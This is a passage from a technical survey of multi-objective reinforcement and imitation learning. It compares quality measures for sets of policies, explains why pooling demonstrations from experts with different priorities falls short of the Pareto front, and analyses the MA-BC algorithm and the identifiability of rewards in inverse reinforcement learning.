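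With two objectives, we can see the connection by measuring the area in polar coordinates. Draw a ray from the reference point at an angle θ to the speed axis. A policy covers the ray up to a distance of min(speed/cos θ, safety/sin θ), where speed and safety are measured from the reference point. The area is then

H(S) = ½ ∫ ρ(θ)² dθ, with θ running from 0 to 90 degrees,

where ρ(θ) is the greatest distance that any policy in the set covers. Each ray corresponds to an imaginary user who wants speed and safety in a fixed ratio and gets no benefit from a surplus of either. From (0, 0), A is best for users who want more than eight times as much speed as safety, and D for those who want more than eight times as much safety as speed. C is best when the ratio of safety to speed is between 1.5 and 8, and B serves everyone else.

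This explains how C can add 6 to the score although no linear weight selects it. If real owners have linear preferences, the extra area doesn't benefit them. If they require, say, a safety score of at least 7, C may be the policy they need, and a measure that ignored it would be flawed. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) argue that we should decide what counts as a solution from what we know about the user's utility function, rather than assume it is the Pareto front. By the same argument, that knowledge should also determine how we score a set of policies.

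### Whether the weights are obeyed

A weight-conditioned policy has to produce the right behaviour for the weights a user sets. Hypervolume does not test this, because the calculation uses only the return vectors, not the weights that produced them. For example, a controller that swaps A and D would drive like D when the owner asks for speed and like A when the owner asks for safety. It would still produce all four return vectors across its settings and score 60.

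Hypervolume can also miss smaller failures. Zhu and colleagues evaluate a weight-conditioned policy at many weights, discard the dominated results and compute the hypervolume of the rest. A controller that drives like E at some weights would lose no hypervolume, as long as it drives like B at another. On a simulated running robot whose objectives are speed and energy saving, their method reached an average hypervolume of 5.77 million after learning from expert programs, against an upper bound of 5.79 million for the demonstrators. This is good evidence that the learner recovered the range of outcomes, but the two figures alone do not establish that the robot ran fast when the weights favored speed.

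A gap of about 0.3% is also hard to interpret without knowing the reference point. In the driving example, removing B reduces the hypervolume by 33% when the reference point is (0, 0), but by only 0.17% when it is (−100, −100).

Two measures from Yang and colleagues directly test whether a controller follows the weights it is given. To compute average utility, an evaluator draws sets of weights at random, gives each set to the controller, scores the resulting policy with that same set and averages the scores. Adaptation error is the average relative gap between these scores and the best attainable scores for the same weights. In the driving example, with weights drawn uniformly, a correct controller has an average utility of 8.01 and an adaptation error of zero, while the controller that swaps A and D has 4.09 and 0.45.

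Yang and colleagues also report a coverage ratio, which combines the share of the learned solutions that are optimal with the share of the optimal solutions that the learner found (within a tolerance). In their experiments, coverage and obedience could differ widely. In a navigation task with six objectives and 64 optimal outcomes, an older method called MOFQI had a coverage ratio of only 0.197 but an adaptation error of 0.176, which means it missed most of the optimal policies but came within about 18% of the best utility on average. On Deep Sea Treasure, another method had a much higher coverage ratio of 0.751 but an adaptation error of 34.6. Because the error is relative, it can become very large where the best attainable utility is close to zero.

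Unlike calculating average utility, calculating adaptation error requires knowing the best attainable utility for every weight. Both measures require the true rewards, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

### Expected utility

Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, object that the usual measures do not directly express what a set of policies is worth to its user, and they propose two that do. The expected utility score takes the best scalarised return in the set for each choice of weights and averages it over an assumed distribution of weights. Maximal utility loss is the most utility that any user could lose by having this set instead of the optimal one.

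With linear weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected utility score of the full driving set is

∫₀^{4/11} (10 − 9w) dw + ∫_{4/11}^{5/7} (6 + 2w) dw + ∫_{5/7}^{1} (1 + 9w) dw ≈ 3.04 + 2.48 + 2.49 = 8.01.

The three terms come from D, B and A, each over the range of weights where it is best. C contributes no term, so the score is 8.01 with or without it. The next table shows how much each score falls when we remove one policy from the full set.

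| Policy removed | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 22 | 0.29 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0.23 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 22 | 0.39 |

D is the most valuable policy by expected utility, and C has no value. When the policies are ranked by hypervolume from (0, 0) instead, B comes first and A and D tie for last. The two measures can also disagree about which of two sets is better. B alone has a larger hypervolume from (0, 0) than A, C and D together, but a lower expected utility (7.00 versus 7.78).

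Expected utility requires a value assumption about the distribution of weights, which amounts to a claim about who the users are. If all owners have weights between 0.4 and 0.7, B alone achieves the same expected utility as the full set (7.10 with weights uniform over that range), and A and D add nothing. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 also depends on units, as the weights do. Maximal utility loss needs no estimate of how common each preference is, but it considers only the worst-served user. BCD has a maximal loss of 2, for the owner who cares only about speed and gets B's score of 8 instead of A's 10.

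Expected utility also depends on an assumed utility function. *Performance indicators*, part of the documentation of the MORL-Baselines software library, describes a function that computes expected utility from a front, a list of weights and a utility function, which is the weighted sum unless the programmer supplies another. The inputs don't record which weight produced which policy, so the controller that swaps A and D still gets the full 8.01. The swap affects the score only when expected utility is computed from the controller's own response to each weight.

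All of these scores also ignore variation between runs when they are applied to expected returns. Suppose B's safety score of 6 is the average of trips that score 12 and trips that score 0. The hypervolume is still 60 and the expected utility is still 8.01. A set that scores well on averages may therefore lack the policy needed by someone with only one attempt, such as the patient choosing a treatment in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021).

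### Spacing and distance to the front

Many papers report sparsity alongside hypervolume. Zhu and colleagues calculate it by sorting the policies' scores on each objective, squaring the gaps between neighbouring scores, adding up the squares and dividing by the number of policies minus one. Lower sparsity is better. For policies A to D, the gaps are 2, 4 and 3 in speed and 2, 2 and 5 in safety, so the sparsity is (4 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 25)/3 ≈ 20.7.

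Sparsity improves when scores are closely and evenly spaced, regardless of the range they cover. Removing A improves it from 20.7 to 16.5, even though A is the best policy for the owner who wants speed. Keeping only C and D improves it further, to 13. Sparsity also depends on the units, since doubling the speed scores quadruples the speed part of the sum. A low sparsity is therefore informative only when another measure shows that the set covers the front, which is presumably why Zhu and colleagues report it with hypervolume. Kim and colleagues add a coverage ratio and print an "oracle" score next to their learners' scores, which gives readers a scale for judging the differences.

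When the true front is known, researchers can measure how far a set is from it. A common measure is inverted generational distance, the average distance from chosen target points on the front to the nearest solution in the set (Ishibuchi, Masuda and colleagues, 2014). With A, B, C and D as the targets, ABD lacks only C, which is 3.61 from D, so its score is 3.61/4 ≈ 0.90. BCD lacks only A, which is 5.39 from B, so its score is 5.39/4 ≈ 1.35. Lower is better, so ABD scores better here, as it does on expected utility, while BCD scores better on sparsity and on hypervolume from (0, 0).

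The distance depends on the choice of target points, and it can contradict dominance. If the targets are only A and D, the average distance is 6.72 for B and 6.36 for E, so E gets the better score although B is both faster and safer. *A Study on Performance Evaluation Ability of a Modified Inverted Generational Distance* (2015) examines a modified version, IGD+, that avoids such contradictions. It counts a solution's shortfalls from a target and ignores any surplus, which reduces the distances to 3 for B and 4.5 for E. IGD+ still depends on the choice of targets, and clustering them in one part of the front gives more weight to the users who prefer that part. Evenly spread targets do not guarantee a varied set either. Ishibuchi and colleagues report that with many objectives, the set with the best inverted generational distance can cover much less of the front than a fully spread one.

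## Why demonstrations with different priorities cannot simply be pooled

The simplest way to learn from several experts is to pool their records into one dataset and train a policy to imitate them. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe this as common practice in robotics and in the pretraining of language models. Pooling helps when the experts share priorities, because each expert's records fill gaps in the others'. But when their priorities differ, the resulting policy can do worse on every objective than an achievable compromise.

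### A corridor with two prizes

Five cells in a row are numbered 1 to 5. Cells 1 and 5 each hold a prize worth 1, and a run ends when the agent reaches either of them. The two prizes are the two objectives. One expert always walks left and the other always walks right. Suppose we record one step by each expert in each inner cell (2, 3 and 4). The pooled dataset then has one step left and one step right for every inner cell, so a policy cloned from it follows a random walk, going either way with probability ½.

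With a discount of 0.9, a prize reached after t steps is worth 0.9ᵗ. If v₂, v₃ and v₄ are the expected values of the left prize from the three inner cells, then

v₂ = 0.9(½ + ½v₃), v₃ = 0.9(½v₂ + ½v₄), v₄ = 0.9(½v₃).

The solution has v₃ ≈ 0.34. The right prize is worth the same by symmetry, so the clone earns about (0.34, 0.34) from the middle. An agent that tosses a coin once to choose a side and then keeps to it earns (0.405, 0.405). It reaches a prize in two steps, whereas the clone needs four on average because it keeps turning back, which neither expert did. The loss grows with the length of the corridor. With eleven cells, the clone would earn about 0.10 on each objective, compared with 0.30 for the agent that tosses a coin once.

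Recording whole walks from each inner cell helps a little. The left expert passes through cell 2 from all three starting cells, but the right expert does so only when it starts there. The clone therefore goes left in cell 2 three times out of four, and right in cell 4 equally often. It earns about (0.38, 0.38), which is still too low.

The next table averages results over runs that start equally often in each inner cell. The clone in the last row is the random walk.

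| Policy | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Left prize | Right prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left expert | left | left | left | 0.813 | 0 |
| Nearer prize, left from the middle | left | left | right | 0.570 | 0.300 |
| Nearer prize, right from the middle | left | right | right | 0.300 | 0.570 |
| Right expert | right | right | right | 0 | 0.813 |
| Nearer prize, coin toss in the middle | left | either | right | 0.435 | 0.435 |
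| One expert per run, chosen by coin toss | – | – | – | 0.407 | 0.407 |
| Pooled clone | either | either | either | 0.366 | 0.366 |

The best even-handed policy randomises in only one cell. Choosing an expert at random for each run does worse, because half the runs from cells 2 and 4 then head for the farther prize. The pooled clone randomises in every cell and does worst.

### Averages that fall below the front

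The last two rows show two kinds of averaging. A clone trained state by state averages the experts' actions. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues note that training on whole trajectories instead averages how often the experts visit each state and take each action, and so averages their returns. Training on whole trajectories avoids the turning back, but the average of two points on the front can still lie below it. In the driving example, an even mixture of A and D scores (5.5, 5.5), which is worse on both objectives than B's (8, 6).

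A policy cloned from pooled demonstrations can fall short of the Pareto front however much data it is trained on. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove this with a task that has one state and three actions, with rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5/6, 5/6). One expert always takes the first action, the other always takes the second, and each supplies half the records. Both experts are Pareto-optimal because each earns the maximum on one objective. The pooled clone picks each of their actions half the time, so it averages 0.5 per step on each objective, against 5/6 for the third action. The shortfall on each objective is a third of a point per step, or about 3.3 points over a run with discount factor γ = 0.9. Separate clones of the two experts would not discover the third action either, because nobody demonstrated it, but each would be Pareto-optimal.

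Unequal amounts of data cause a further distortion. Suppose the corridor records contain nine steps left for every step right in each inner cell. Starting from the middle, the clone earns about (0.77, 0.01). An agent that chose a side once, with the same nine-to-one odds, would earn about (0.73, 0.08). The pooled clone therefore earns the minority roughly an eighth of what a single random choice would.

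*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) reports a related effect in robots learning tasks that combine several behaviours. In its experiments, policies trained on too few examples of one behaviour succeeded at it significantly less often than a policy trained on balanced data, which for a picking task meant 21 demonstrations of each of three behaviours. The paper also proves that when every state–action pair counts equally, the learned policy follows the best-represented behaviour. Balancing the data is a sensible remedy when the behaviours are parts of one task, but it does not help in the corridor, where perfectly balanced records produced the random walk.

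### Remedies for other kinds of disagreement

Demonstrators can also differ in skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models each demonstrator's data as a mixture of the same two components, optimal and suboptimal behaviour, in proportions that vary by demonstrator. The learner therefore has one optimal policy to find and good reason to trust some demonstrators more than others. The two corridor experts, by contrast, never make a mistake, yet no single policy produced both sets of records.

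Another approach is to select whom to imitate. In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2024) estimate how much a group's score would change if one agent replaced a randomly selected one, and imitate only agents with a good influence. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues object that this method includes or excludes all of an agent's data. With two experts, the learner must still either pool all the data or discard one expert's.

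Designers can also try to prevent disagreement while they collect the data. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) measures how well a new person's demonstrations fit an existing policy and prompts that person to give compatible ones. With just five demonstrations, this raised the success rate by up to 25 percentage points. The method suits people who have different habits but want the same result. If a pilot flies slowly to save the battery, however, it would remove the preference the learner is supposed to capture.

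### Cloning each expert separately

Cloning each expert separately avoids the averaging problem but needs a lot of data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues calculate that about |X|/((1 − γ)²ε) records from an expert are enough to bring the clone within ε of the front, where |X| is the number of states. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, this is about 20,000 records per expert.

A learner that uses only one expert's records cannot avoid the growth with the number of states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves lower bounds that apply to any learner, whereas an earlier, well-known example applied only to a particular strategy. To do better, a learner must also use the other experts' records, which can only work if the experts agree in many states.

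### How similar neighbouring policies are

There is some reason to expect agreement. When mixtures are allowed, the Pareto front consists of flat pieces whose corners are deterministic policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that neighbouring corners of such a front almost always differ in the action taken in only one state. In the corridor example, the policies in the first four rows of the table are the corners of the front, and each differs from the next in one cell.

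Li and colleagues use this to search the Pareto front. Their algorithm starts from one Pareto-optimal policy, tries every policy that takes a different action in exactly one state, keeps those that are also on the front, and repeats the process from them. With 100 states and four actions, each policy has only 300 such variants, out of 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. An imitation learner cannot run this search because it has no rewards.

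"Almost always" here means for almost all possible rewards and transition probabilities, but the exceptions include some popular benchmarks. In grid worlds with whole-number rewards, several policies can have the same return vector. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues found two corners in Deep Sea Treasure whose neighbours differ in more than one state. They therefore prove the more general result that if two neighbouring Pareto-optimal policies differ in k states, a chain of k single-state changes leads from one to the other, and every policy along the way is Pareto-optimal.

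The proof relies on two neighbouring policies both being optimal for some choice of preference weights. Wherever the policies differ, their actions are equally good under those weights, so swapping one action for the other keeps the weighted score at its maximum. Repeating the swap state by state gives the chain, which Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call a Pareto path.

This result makes it plausible that sharing data will help, but doesn't guarantee it, because the result concerns neighbours on the front and two experts may be far apart. The corridor experts are at opposite ends and disagree in every inner cell, so demonstrations from one don't help in learning the other's policy.

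### Splitting only where the experts disagree

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' algorithm, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), pools the records state by state. It takes one labelled dataset per expert and works as follows:

1. Find every state that appears in at least two experts' datasets with different actions. These are the diverging states.
2. Remove all records of those states from the pooled data. What remains is the common dataset.
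3. For each expert, train a clone on the common dataset together with all of that expert's own records.

The method returns one policy per expert. In a diverging state, each policy learns only from its own expert's actions. In any other state in the data, it can learn from any expert who visited that state. In states that no expert visited, the version in the proof picks actions at random.

If two drivers take the same road out of town and separate at a junction, MA-BC trains each driver's clone on both drivers' records of the shared road but keeps their records from the junction apart. However, it treats a state as diverging as soon as any two experts disagree there. If nine out of ten drivers turn left at a junction and the tenth turns right, MA-BC does not pool the nine drivers' records of that junction, even though doing so would do no harm.

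### The error bound, term by term

For rewards between 0 and 1 and deterministic experts, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that the clone of expert ℓ is within ε_ℓ of the front, where

ε_ℓ = C_ℓ M / (e(1 − γ)²N) + K / (e(1 − γ)²N_ℓ).

M is the number of states in which all the experts agree, and K is the number in which at least two disagree. N is the total number of records, N_ℓ is the number from expert ℓ, and e ≈ 2.718.

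The first term covers the common states. The clone acts correctly in such a state once any expert has recorded it, so the total N appears in the denominator. If a state makes up a fraction p of the visits, N records all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and the clone can then make errors on that fraction of visits. The product p(1 − p)ᴺ never exceeds 1/(eN), because a state still missing after many records is likely to be rare. Summing over M states gives M/(eN). The factor 1/(1 − γ)² converts wrong actions into lost return, since a run has roughly 1/(1 − γ) chances for a mistake and each mistake can reduce later rewards by up to 1/(1 − γ).

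The second term does the same for the diverging states. Only expert ℓ's own records are sure to be correct in those states, so the term uses N_ℓ instead of N. But K may be much smaller than the total number of states.

The coefficient C_ℓ measures overlap as the largest ratio, across common states, of how often expert ℓ visits a state to how often that state appears in the pooled data. If all the experts visit the common states equally often, C_ℓ is 1. If no other expert visits the states that expert ℓ visits, C_ℓ rises to N/N_ℓ, which cancels the benefit of the larger dataset.

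The following table applies the bound to an invented task with two experts, 100 states (five of them diverging) and γ = 0.9. No return can exceed 10. All figures are for expert 1. The figures for separate cloning assume that behavior in all 100 states is learned from that expert's records alone.

| Records from expert 1 | Records from expert 2 | Separate cloning | MA-BC, equal visits | MA-BC, no overlap |
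|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 7.36 | 0.72 | 7.36 |

With equal datasets and equal visits, MA-BC roughly halves the bound. An expert with few records can gain much more. Expert 1's 500 records alone guarantee almost nothing on a scale of 10, but adding the other expert's data gives expert 1's clone about the same guarantee as training on 5,000 records from expert 1.

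The proof also bounds the expected gap between each clone's return and its own expert's return on every objective. This is slightly stronger than showing that the clones are close to the front. The difference matters to a user who wants a particular compromise, because a clone of the cautious driver that drove like A would also be on the front.

### A matching lower bound

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that methods that learn from fixed records and return one policy per expert cannot, in general, avoid the dependence on overlap. For any such method, they construct a two-objective task in which the error is at least a constant fraction of the same two terms, until the loss reaches its maximum.

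The construction adapts an older idea that *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) describes for a single expert. Each ordinary state has one good action, which earns a reward and leads to another ordinary state drawn at random. Any other action sends the agent to a dead end with no further reward. If a state is missing from the demonstrations, the learner can only guess the good action, and it is right at most half the time.

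The version for several experts has one common block of such states and a private block for each expert. Expert ℓ enters the common block with probability p_ℓ and its private block otherwise. Records from both experts show the good actions in the common block, but only expert ℓ's own records show those in its private block. If both experts supply the same number of records, with p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1, the overlap coefficients are 1.67 for expert 1 and 0.33 for expert 2. Expert 2 benefits more from pooling because it rarely enters the common block and expert 1's records cover that block well.

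The result means that no offline method can improve the worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. Better results are still possible on easier tasks or with more information. For a single expert, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* describes an algorithm that uses known transition probabilities to make the error grow more slowly with task length.

### When missing disagreement counts as agreement

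MA-BC can separate the experts only in states where their demonstrations show different actions. If only one expert's demonstrations include a state, the algorithm treats the state as common and assigns that expert's action to all the experts.

Pooling can fail with only two recorded steps in the corridor. Suppose the left expert recorded one step, left from cell 4, and the right expert recorded one step, right from cell 3. No cell appears in both datasets, so both clones learn both steps. From the middle, each clone goes right to cell 4, then left to cell 3, and repeats this forever, earning (0, 0). Clones trained separately that guess in unrecorded cells would earn about (0.52, 0) and (0, 0.68).

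A third record shows the left expert going left in cell 3, which reveals the conflict there. The left clone now earns about (0.68, 0). The right clone is still stuck because it keeps going left in cell 4, a move copied from the left expert, until the right expert's own records include that cell.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues observed the same problem in Deep Sea Treasure, with one expert that minimised time and another that sought the largest treasure. After five trajectories from each, the clone of the time-saving expert had borrowed many useful actions from the treasure seeker, but in four cells the borrowed actions led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 trajectories from each, conflicts had appeared in three of those cells, and the clone had returned to the time-saving expert's actions there.

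The error bound allows for such mistakes, since it counts an error in every diverging state missing from the expert's own data. The correction is therefore reliable with enough data. But with small datasets, which are the main reason to pool, MA-BC may strongly favor a wrong action where a policy cloned from that expert's data alone would choose more or less at random.

### When nobody has labelled the experts

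Sometimes the records do not show who produced them. A program can still find the diverging states by looking for states with more than one recorded action, but this does not show which actions came from the same expert. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use whole trajectories to group the actions. If one trajectory goes left in cell 4 and later left in cell 3, the same expert must have taken both actions.

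The algorithm draws a graph with one node for each action observed in a diverging state, and links two nodes if some trajectory contains both. Each connected group of nodes represents one expert. The algorithm trains a clone on each group's data combined with the common data.

The error bound gains a third term, proportional to (K − 1)(1 − q)ᴺ, where q is a lower limit on the probability that a single sample supplies any given link needed to connect an expert's actions. This term shrinks quickly as the number of samples, N, grows. With K = 5 diverging states and q = 0.01, the bound on the probability of a broken graph is above 1, and so useless, after 100 samples, but below 0.0002 after 1,000. Whether every method's error must include a term of this kind is still an open question.

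With three or more experts, the algorithm also requires that no two of them take the same action in any diverging state. Otherwise a shared node connects their groups and the learner pools the groups again. If three drivers disagree at a junction with only two exits, for example, two of them must take the same exit, which violates this condition. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues sketch a method without this requirement, but it involves an NP-hard search, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

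Human error is another risk. If a right-going expert stepped left by mistake in just one trajectory, that trajectory would link the two groups in the corridor. The mistake would matter much less with labelled data, because the labels would still show whose trajectory it was.

### Tests on three discrete tasks

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compared pooled cloning, separate cloning and MA-BC on Deep Sea Treasure, Resource Gathering and a new task called Slippery Y-Maze. In Resource Gathering, an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies. Each test used two experts with extreme priorities, such as one that sought only gold and one that sought only gems. They scored each method by its distance to the Pareto front, after rescaling each objective by its range. The front included mixtures of Pareto-optimal policies.

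Over 100 trials, the results matched the theory on all three tasks. The policy cloned from pooled data stayed away from the Pareto front even as the data grew. The policies cloned separately approached the front, and MA-BC did so with fewer records than they needed.

As in the corridor, the pooled clone in Deep Sea Treasure randomised in every state where the experts disagreed, while the nearest policy on the front randomised in only one state. There, it chose between two adjacent treasures.

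Hesitation does more harm in the Slippery Y-Maze. The agent climbs a stem of 20 cells, then turns left for a gem or right for gold along branches of 10 cells. Every move in the stem, including the fork at the top, carries a 10% risk of ending the run with nothing. Even an agent that never hesitates gets from the bottom of the stem into a branch only about 12% of the time.

The pooled clone probably fails because runs start in every part of the maze. A gold seeker that starts in the gem branch has to turn round, so the experts disagree along both branches and the clone wanders back through the dangerous fork. If it moved either way with equal probability in the branches, it would collect a prize after just under half of its arrivals at the fork, compared with 90% for either expert. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say that the experts disagree only at the fork, but this cannot explain the failure,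 because a clone that chose a branch there with equal probability and then followed it would stay on the front.

Further tests varied the overlap between the experts. In the task built for the lower bound, MA-BC's advantage grew as the overlap coefficient fell. In Deep Sea Treasure and Resource Gathering, it grew as the starting positions became more random, which made the experts' paths cross more often. The main comparison used uniformly random starting positions, which favoured MA-BC, so the gain may be smaller when every demonstration starts from the same place.

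All these experts were programs that followed Pareto-optimal policies exactly. The tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they do not include the lapses and changes of mind of human demonstrators.

### Continuous states and the choice of tolerance

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so two experts almost never visit exactly the same state. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, δ, to MA-BC. A clone may use another expert's record if its own expert has a record in a state at most δ away and the two actions differ by no more than L times the distance between the states. L limits how much the expert's action can change per unit of distance between states.

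This version is more cautious in one respect, since the learner borrows an action only near a state where its own expert acted similarly, but it can introduce a lasting error. Suppose the learner's expert always chooses an action equal to twice the state, so that L = 2, and the learner has recorded action 2 in state 1. Another expert's record of action 1 in state 1.5 passes the test when δ is at least 0.5, because the actions differ by 1 and the limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The right action in state 1.5 is 3. In general, a borrowed action can be wrong by up to twice L times the distance between the two states.

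The test case was a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and four controls. One expert favoured speed and the other saved energy. Increasing the tolerance at first brought the clone closer to the front, but beyond some point the borrowed actions were too inaccurate and the error rose again. With little data, a large tolerance greatly improved the clone of the energy-saving expert. With more data, a small tolerance gave the lowest error, and the best tolerance was smaller with a sample size of 100 than with 40.

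Sheebaelhamd and colleagues call this extension a heuristic and have no guarantee for it. It largely loses the self-correction of the discrete version because exact conflicts almost never occur, so a designer has to reduce δ as the data grow. In the experiment, they also calculated L from the experts' true controllers, but a learner that has only demonstrations would have to estimate it. If the estimate is too low, the learner discards useful records, and if it is too high, the learner accepts actions that reflect the other expert's priorities.

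## Inferring hidden objectives and building trade-offs nobody demonstrated

MA-BC returns one policy per expert, so if only A and D left records, it cannot return B. To produce B, a learner needs some idea of what the experts wanted and what a person with other priorities would have done. Multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a vector of rewards, with one entry for each objective, and each expert's weights. The main obstacle is that very different objectives can explain the same driving.

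### One set of choices, many sets of objectives

Suppose every expert ℓ maximises a weighted sum of rewards, w_ℓ·r(s,a). Take any invertible matrix M, replace the rewards r with r′ = Mr, and replace each expert's weights with w_ℓ′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw_ℓ. Then

w_ℓ′·r′ = w_ℓᵀM⁻¹Mr = w_ℓ·r.

Each expert's scalar reward is unchanged for every action in every state, so each expert behaves as before. A learner therefore cannot tell from any number of demonstrations whether the objectives are r or r′.

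For example, a cautious owner might put a weight of 0.4 on speed, and a hurried one 0.6. The next table describes both owners using three different pairs of objectives.

| Objectives | Cautious owner's weights | Hurried owner's weights | Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed; safety | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | A, B, C, D |
| Cautious owner's reward; hurried owner's reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | B |
| Speed minus 3 × safety; safety | 0.4, 1.8 | 0.6, 2.2 | A, B, C, D, E |

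Each owner's scores for the policies are the same in every row, with B at 6.8 for the cautious owner and 7.2 for the hurried owner, but the Pareto front changes. In the second row, B dominates every other policy because both owners score it highest. In the third row, B no longer dominates E, because E scores −9 on the first objective and B scores −10.

Some conclusions do not depend on the choice of objectives. A half-and-half blend of the two owners' rewards is the same scalar reward in all three rows. If both owners really put positive weights on speed and safety, so does every blend of their rewards, and the best policy for each blend is therefore Pareto-optimal for the true objectives. *Identifiable Latent Bandits* (2024) uses the same algebra for personalised decisions. It recovers the hidden variables behind a person's outcomes only up to an invertible matrix and a constant, but the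 coefficients change to compensate, so the predicted rewards are still correct.

Comparing people can narrow down their hidden objectives. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) considers several people whose rewards depend on some hidden variables that they all share and others that they don't. It proves that a learner can isolate the shared variables if everyone's reward depends on all of them and no unwanted variable is common to everyone. But the learner recovers these variables only up to an invertible transformation, so it could discover that two things matter to every driver without finding out that they are speed and safety. To identify them, it needs outside information, such as named features or experts whose weights are already known.

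### What several experts can reveal

A single expert's scalar reward is already ambiguous. Suppose we add v(s) to the reward in each state s and subtract γv(s′) for the state s′ that follows. Over a run these terms cancel, except for the value of the starting state, which no policy can influence, so the best policy stays the same. Researchers call this potential shaping. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who randomise but favour better actions. For any function v, the reward

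r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

makes the observed policy π optimal. The sum runs over possible next states, T(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′, and λ measures how much the expert values randomness. In a task with 100 states, the demonstrations therefore leave 100 numbers free.

A second expert helps if they pursue the same reward in a different environment. Each expert gives one such formula for the same r, and subtracting one from the other leaves a linear system in the two unknown functions v. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts determine the reward, up to a constant, exactly when the matrix of this system has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. On a grid with 100 cells, observing experts under two levels of random movement, or with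 two discount factors, was enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

The method cannot identify the reward, however many experts it observes, when part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. This matters less if the goal is only to act well in a new environment. On a windy grid, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward from four experts who had faced different wind patterns, but the reward they recovered still produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

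Knowing the reward's features helps even more. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three accounting quantities (sales, capital after depreciation, and investment), the experts' behaviour determined the weights exactly.

The environments also have to differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures the difference as an angle between the experts' transition laws and shows that a reward transfers better when the angle is larger. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environment to watch the expert in next. The learner first cycles through the available environments,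 then picks the one that should add the most information about the reward. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They assume that the features are known and that the expert's reward never changes.

In multi-objective imitation, the experts instead share an environment and differ in their rewards, so each new expert adds an unknown reward rather than another equation for the old one. Shaping does little harm within that environment, because a blend of two shaped rewards equals the blend of the true rewards plus another shaping term, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Shaping becomes a problem when the blended reward has to work on different roads or in a heavier car.

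The scale of each reward is a more immediate problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even a complete record of someone's preferences between gambles over trajectories does not determine the reward's scale, a form of shaping, or the rewards of transitions that never occur. The scale does not matter for one expert, but in a blend it determines how much each expert's reward counts. Suppose two owners have weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on speed, and a learner infers the second owner's reward at twice its proper size. An equal blend then has a weight of 0.63 on speed instead of 0.5.

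### Using the experts' own rewards as objectives

When the objectives are unknown, a learner can use the reward inferred from each expert as an objective instead, as in the second row of the table. *LEMUR*, for example, fits a separate reward to each teacher's choices between pairs of behaviours. Each objective in such a model represents one person's preferences, and a trade-off is a compromise between people.

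With the two owners above, this misses most of the front. A blend that gives the cautious owner's reward a share a and the hurried owner's reward a share 1 − a puts a weight of 0.6 − 0.2a on speed, which falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as a goes from 0 to 1. B is the best policy for every weight from 0.36 to 0.71, so the learner finds B for every value of a and never finds A or D.

The cautious owner's share would have to fall below −0.57 to reach A and rise above 1.18 to reach D. A learner could try shares outside 0 to 1, but it would have no rule for where to stop. Below a share of −2, the blend puts a negative weight on safety and rewards dangerous driving.

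If the two owners share one car and nobody else uses it, B is the right answer, since both would be worse off with A or D. But a manufacturer selling the car to other people may have buyers who prefer A or D, so it could look for demonstrators whose preferences are further apart. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on speed, the blends cover the switching points at 0.36 and 0.71, so the learner can find A, B and D.

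### ParIRL's search between two experts

Kim and colleagues use Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning (ParIRL) to build such intermediate policies from two datasets. They assume that each dataset comes from an optimal policy for some fixed weights and clearly favours a different objective. ParIRL lets the learner act in the environment during training, which MA-BC does not require.

ParIRL starts by running adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) on each dataset separately. AIRL trains two components against each other. One is the policy π, and the other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from π:

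D(s,a,s′) = exp(r̃(s,a,s′)) / (exp(r̃(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s)).

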